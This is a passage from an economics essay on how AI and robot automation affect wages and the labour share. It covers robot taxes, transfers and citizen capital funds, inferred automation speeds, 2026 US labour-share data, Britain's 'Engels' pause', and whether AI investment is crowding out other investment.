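A robot tax raises no money if it is so high that firms stop using robots. In this example, that happens above 87.5%, the rate at which robots just break even. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds the same pattern in a model of households with different skills and wealth. In that model, doubling a small tax on automation raises revenue by less than half, and a tax high enough to stop automation raises none.

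Bayraktar also compares two sets of assumptions about automation. Under the first, which is deliberately harsh, machines displace many low-skilled workers, make it harder for them to gain skills and leave old capital obsolete, so stopping automation doubles consumption. Under the second, machines raise productivity more and do less damage, so stopping automation lowers consumption by 15% and capital by 39%. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, so a tax meant to stop automation could raise or lower consumption. A transfer paid out of actual capital income would be larger when owners gain more.

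Automating at Korinek and Suh's wage-maximising pace eventually gives up almost all the output that full automation would bring. Under full automation, a transfer could give workers the same income from a much larger economy. Slowing automation keeps the market wage higher, so workers do not depend on the government renewing a transfer every year. But for as long as the policy lasts, the government has to keep firms from using machines that would make them much richer.

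Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rank the policies in the opposite order. In their model, taxes on capital income and a universal basic income do not change a firm's incentive to replace workers, and giving workers shares in their firms removes only part of the excess automation. Only a tax on each automated task removes all of it. The rankings differ because automation is excessive in their model but not in the x = 8 economy, where robots raise output and the only problem is who receives it.

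Employment subsidies, which Fornaro and Wolf favour, raise workers' incomes without discouraging work. When firms use robots, they pay people what the equivalent robots cost, so workers receive all of any subsidy for human work. An unconditional payment might lead many to stop working. If everyone did, the government would need half of capital income instead of a quarter to keep them at their old income. Some cruder measures backfire. In Benzell and colleagues' model, restricting labour supply to raise wages, for example through a higher minimum wage, lowers young people's total earnings and therefore their saving.

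The remaining option is to give workers capital. Imas recommends a fund that invests on behalf of all citizens and pays them dividends, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does. Citizens should not be able to sell their stakes, so that nobody loses them through a bad decision, an emergency or fraud. The argument about demand is a reason to give money to people who will spend it, while *Robots Are Us* suggests giving it to people who will save it. A fund can support both spending and saving, because it pays out dividends and keeps the capital invested.

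The fund would have to own 29% of all capital to replace the wages lost when x = 8, a stake worth about fourteen months of pre-robot output. If the government contributes 5% of pre-robot output a year and the fund reinvests its returns, building that stake takes about 18 years at the old return on capital. Starting after the robots arrive takes only about eight years, because capital earns much more, but until then workers get no dividends and live on half their old pay.

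Bayraktar finds that domestic ownership of automation profits makes little difference to the whole economy. Raising the share that domestic households own from zero to 60% increases consumption by only 1.5% in the harsh case. But in that experiment households receive the profits in proportion to the wealth they already have, so the result is weak evidence about a fund that pays people who own nothing.

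### Is a need for redistribution a friction?

Someone could argue that a transition that needs such measures is not frictionless for the people living through it, even if markets work smoothly. On the day robots arrive, the x = 8 economy has no unemployment or idle capital, and it produces two thirds more than before. Yet most people would lose a large part of their income unless a government collected a fifth of output and redistributed it every year from the start.

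Defenders of a frictionless transition can reply that the model shows only a need for redistribution. Nothing is wasted, the gain is large enough to make everyone better off, and states already move large sums between people through taxes and pensions.

The argument that redistribution can make up for lower wages holds for very productive robots, if the transfer begins on time and people go on working, saving and buying. It is weaker for robots near break-even, because there is little gain to share. It also fails when output depends on what workers earn. If lower wages lead people to work, save or buy less, part of the gain may never appear without redistribution.

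## Is automation today fast enough to push wages down?

How soon a government would need transfers on this scale depends on how fast machines are taking over tasks now. Nobody counts these tasks, so economists infer the speed from the labour share and output per worker. American data for 1970 to 2019 imply a speed well below the one at which wages would fall in the long run. Data for the past year imply a speed more than twice as high, but only if automation caused all of the recent fall in the labour share.

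### Inferring the speed

Bond and Kremens make this inference in a draft from March 2026. As in Korinek and Suh's model, output combines tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, and each year machines take over a fraction v of the tasks that people still do. In the limit, machines do everything. Households differ in how well they can hold capital, so some earn more on it than others. The labour share then changes at the rate

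growth of labour share = (1−σ)/σ × growth of output per worker − v/σ

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Growth in output per worker raises the labour share and automation lowers it.

From 1970 to 2019, the American labour share fell by 0.17% a year while output per worker grew by 1.55%. With σ = 1/2, the formula gives an automation rate of v = (1.55 + 0.17)/2, or about 0.9% a year. Bond and Kremens note that this matches Acemoglu's forecast that AI will automate 5% of GDP over ten years, which is 0.5% of GDP a year, or 0.8 to 0.9% of labour income.

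If capital keeps up, automation at speed v lets output grow by v/(1−σ) a year. When that exceeds the fastest rate at which capital can grow, capital takes nearly all income in the end. The condition is

v/(1−σ) > output per unit of capital under full automation − depreciation − households' discount rate

Nobody knows how much a unit of capital would produce under full automation, but it should be at least what capital earns today. Bond and Kremens estimate today's return at 11.1% by dividing a capital share of 0.4 by a capital stock worth 3.63 years of output. Subtracting depreciation of 4.32% and a discount rate of 2% leaves about 4.8%. The left-hand side is only 1.7% with σ = 0.5 and 1.9% with σ = 0.7, so automation would have to be roughly two and a half to three times as fast before nearly all income went to capital.

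Automation has to be faster to push wages down than to push the labour share towards zero. Under Korinek and Suh's speed limits, if σ = 1/2 and capital can grow by at most 4.8% a year, the labour share tends to zero once machines take over 2.4% of the remaining human tasks a year, and the wage falls once they take over more than 4.8%.

The calculation attributes all growth in output per worker to automation, which is surely too much. Correcting this wouldn't change the conclusion. If workers had become 1% more productive each year independently of automation, v would be under 0.4%, but their own progress would add 1 percentage point to long-run growth. The sum to compare with capital's limit would still be 1.7%.

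The assumption about saving matters far more. Households that let their wealth grow at the return minus 2% consume 2% of their wealth a year. If capital produces 11.1% of its value a year, they save about 82% of output. Households that save a fifth of output, as in the Solow examples, could not replace worn-out capital at that return. For their saving to make capital grow by 1.7% a year, capital would have to produce about 30% of its value each year under full automation, almost three times what it earns now. With ordinary saving, then, even the pace of automation of the past fifty years might drive the labour share to zero if it continued forever.

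### What if AI is faster?

Instead of the historical speed of automation, we can use the speeds implied by Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030. In their "substantial" scenario, people lose 6.75% of their tasks in three and a half years, or 2% a year, after subtracting AI use that only assists people and new tasks. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| | Human tasks lost each year, net of new ones | The same, if older automation continues alongside |
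|---|---|---|
| United States, 1970–2019 | 0.9% | |
| Modest scenario | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Substantial scenario | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Extreme scenario | 9.0% | 9.9% |

In the modest scenario, automation stays below the 2.4% threshold at which wages would start to fall, however one counts. In the substantial scenario, it crosses the threshold if AI adds to the automation that was happening anyway. In the extreme scenario, it runs at about twice the threshold.

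Bond and Kremens's method can show that automation is below the threshold but not that it is above it, because 11.1% is only a lower bound on what capital would produce under full automation. With Korinek and Suh's value of 50%, capital could grow by up to 44% a year, and even the extreme scenario would be below the threshold. The threshold also describes the long-run result of automating at a constant speed, so a few years above it would lower the labour share but not bring it near zero.

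### How far has the labour share fallen?

Autor and Kausik's figures for the labour share, 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019, imply a fall of almost 0.5% a year, nearly three times the rate that Bond and Kremens use. For 1954 to 2019, Autor and Kausik report a decline of only 0.1% a year in another series. These differences have little effect on the inferred speed of automation, which would be 1% instead of 0.9% if the labour share had fallen by 0.5% a year.

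In the official quarterly series for the American nonfarm business sector, the labour share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The 67.8% figure for 1987 comes from a different series, so comparing it with the latest figure gives a fall of 15 points that appears in neither series.

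Another official measure is lower still. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure covers the whole economy and counts only what employers pay to employees. The Bureau's series includes the self-employed, so statisticians have to decide how much of a shop owner's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the shop.

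Depreciation also complicates the comparison. With Bond and Kremens's figures, replacing worn-out capital takes 15.7% of output, so a labour share of 60% is 71% of what remains. Suppose capital wore out at 5% a year instead of 4.32% because firms owned more computer chips and fewer buildings. The labour share of total output could then drop to 58.2% while workers still received 71% of income after depreciation. A boom in short-lived computing equipment may therefore lower the labour share without making the owners of capital better off relative to workers.

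Economists disagree about the cause too. Autor and Kausik list technology, globalisation, market structure, weaker unions and an ageing population among the leading explanations. The timing is evidence against AI as the main cause. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001. The labour share had stayed between 60% and 65% for decades before that. Older kinds of automation could still be responsible, since factories and offices were replacing people with machines long before 2001.

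### Britain, 1800 to 1840

The best-known case of output growing while wages stood still is British industrialisation. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Allen called these decades "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. After the pause, from 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by about 90% and real wages by about 120%.

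Allen's explanation resembles the simulations of Berg and colleagues. New machines raised the demand for capital, which raised profits. Most saving came out of profits, so higher profits paid for more capital. Once there was enough capital, wages rose along with productivity.

Wages in Britain were flat while output per worker rose 37%, so the labour share fell by 27%, or 0.8% a year. In Bond and Kremens's formula, wages stay flat when the speed of automation equals the growth of output per worker, which in Britain was also 0.8% a year. Automation in the United States after 1970 was slightly faster than this, yet real pay rose because output per worker grew twice as fast as in Britain. Bond and Kremens's result doesn't rule out a pause like the British one, because automation far slower than the long-run threshold can still hold wages down for forty years if capital is slow to arrive.

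Historians disagree about both the facts and the cause. Allen's wage series builds on one by Charles Feinstein, who found very little improvement in workers' living standards before the middle of the nineteenth century. Gregory Clark, using different data on wages and prices, found much faster growth in real wages. The result depends heavily on the price of food and on which workers' wages are used to represent those of all workers.

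Even if Allen's figures are right, they do not isolate the effect of automation, because other things changed too. Britain was at war with France for most of the time up to 1815, and the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson argued that government borrowing for the war crowded out private investment. The population of England and Wales also grew by almost 80% between 1801 and 1841, and in the Solow model a growing workforce can lower the wage without any new technology.

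### Pay, jobs and productivity in 2026

American output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while real hourly pay, including benefits, rose by 0.7%. A decline in the labour share accounts for the gap. The share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier in data published before the latest revision, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. Subtracting that 1.6% from the 2.4% rise in output per hour leaves 0.8%, close to the measured rise in pay. In the year to the second quarter, real hourly pay fell by 0.1%, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in September.

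With the latest figures and σ = 1/2, Bond and Kremens's formula gives an automation speed of about 2% a year, more than double the historical 0.9%. At that speed, v/(1−σ) is 4%, still under the limit of 4.8%. With σ = 0.7, v/(1−σ) is about 6%, which is over the limit.

This result is as much a reason to doubt the formula as to worry about the economy, because the formula attributes every change in the labour share to automation. Consumer prices rose by about 3.5% over the year, and most employers adjust pay only once a year. When inflation outpaces those adjustments, real pay and the labour share fall for a while even if machines replace no workers. Profits also rise quickly when demand is strong. Outside finance, corporate profits per unit of output were 18.7% higher than a year earlier, while labour costs per unit were 0.8% lower.

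Economists have mostly found little effect of AI on productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that the effect has been small so far and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, takes the same view in a business magazine article, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). According to the article, the low labour share predates the AI boom and did not result from it. Scheid (2026), writing for the financial data company S&P Global, instead attributes higher productivity and a shrinking labour share at least partly to AI adoption.

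The recent pickup in productivity growth is modest by historical standards. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947. In manufacturing, where industrial robots are most common, output per hour has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year.

The evidence on employment is also mixed. Total hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year and not at all in the third quarter. Firms may need fewer people, but Barr (2026) pointed out in February, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that the labour force had hardly grown either. With few new people looking for work, weak hiring need not raise unemployment, which Barr judged to be near its long-run level. Carollo and colleagues find some effect of AI on people at the start of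 their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later.

### Is AI investment crowding out other investment?

In Berg and colleagues' simulations, wages fall mainly because investors buy robots and let other capital shrink. The present boom is large enough to make this possible. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the United States spent on canals, railways or electrification. Capital spending by the five largest technology companies involved should pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the cash their businesses generate, so they increasingly rely on borrowing and leasing.

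The data-centre boom has had a small direct effect on output. Furman simulated it in the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy and found that GDP was only 0.3% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than it would have been without the data centres. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports made up about 1 point of that, and buying imported equipment adds nothing to American output. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom, GDP was 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. These estimates cover the effects of spending and exclude any productivity gain from using AI. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses and may understate them.

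Other investment has meanwhile shrunk. Furman calculates that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction of non-residential buildings other than data centres and power plants fell by 13% after adjusting for costs. Factory construction fell by 22%, and office and warehouse construction by 13% each.

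Other investment has fallen by about half as much as AI spending has risen above trend. The trade figures are also consistent with crowding out. A country can invest more without cutting back elsewhere by borrowing from abroad, which widens its trade deficit. But Furman finds the overall trade balance roughly unchanged, because changes in other imports and exports offset the surge in AI equipment imports. The resources must therefore have come from higher saving at home, lower investment elsewhere or both.

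Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in a December 2025 talk, *Artificial intelligence structural shifts and monetary policy* (2025), that the AI sector's demand for capital raises financing costs for everyone and leads other industries to invest less, especially those that need a lot of capital. Higher prices can have the same effect. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that AI demand has pushed up the price of inputs such as memory chips, which is making consumer electronics more expensive.

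Firms have other reasons to build less. Inflation above the Federal Reserve's target keeps interest rates up, whatever its cause. Many offices have stood partly empty since the pandemic, and factory construction is falling from the peak it reached after Congress voted large subsidies in 2022. No published estimate separates these causes from competition with data centres.

Even if AI spending caused the whole decline, the effect on wages so far would be small. A fall in private investment of 0.7% of GDP reduces a capital stock worth 3.63 years of GDP by about 0.2% a year, or 1% after five years. A 1% shortfall is a quarter of the one in Berg and colleagues' twenty-year slump, and by their rule it would lower the wage by about 0.7%. Part of the decline is also in housing, which workers do not use in their jobs.

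Too little AI investment could hurt workers more than too much. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, the average wage rises slightly and the capital stock grows by about 14% by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh's projected build-out would add at most 1% a year to the capital stock, or 3.5% by 2030, even if it displaced no other investment. If AI spread as fast as in the "substantial" scenario with so little new capital, the average wage would be lower than it would have been without AI.

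### Rival explanations for the same figures

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the labour share falls by about 8% a year and the economy ends up growing by 15% a year. American data show nothing close to this yet, although the scenario starts slowly and its first year would look fairly ordinary.

The milder scenarios are harder to tell apart. The labour share falls by 1.9% a year in the substantial scenario and by 0.3% in the modest one. In the United States it fell by 1.6% over the past year, which is close to the substantial scenario. But that scenario also has AI raising GDP substantially, and Carollo and colleagues find hardly any effect on productivity so far. Either something other than AI must explain most of the recent fall, or AI is replacing workers without making firms much more productive, which is the mediocre kind of automation that hurts wages most. Productivity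 growth of 2.4% a year is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, since ordinary progress may be raising productivity while AI adds little.

Measurement error also hides small effects. In its latest release, the Bureau raised its estimate of third-quarter output growth by 1.2 percentage points at an annual rate, which is 0.3% of output. This correction is as large as the effect Furman attributes to the whole data-centre boom after two years.

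Market power and automation both lower the labour share, but only automation should raise investment, because firms need machines to replace workers but not to charge higher prices. American business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982, which fits automation better. However, almost all the growth in investment is in AI, where investors are betting on future returns. If those returns never come, the boom will have been poor evidence of how profitable it is to replace workers.

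A steady rise in the return on ordinary capital would be a clearer sign that machines were competing with workers for equipment. Statisticians do not observe this return directly, and the interest rate on safe government bonds is a poor substitute because the two have often moved differently. The national accounts also do not record what equipment is used for. A server that drafts a lawyer's documents and one that replaces the lawyer's assistant both appear as investment in computers.

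Wage data are fairly good but may come too late to warn of a collapse in pay. In Korinek and Suh's example with strongly complementary tasks, pay is still rising shortly before it collapses. Rising pay today is evidence that capital has kept up with automation so far, but it cannot show how many tasks are left for humans.
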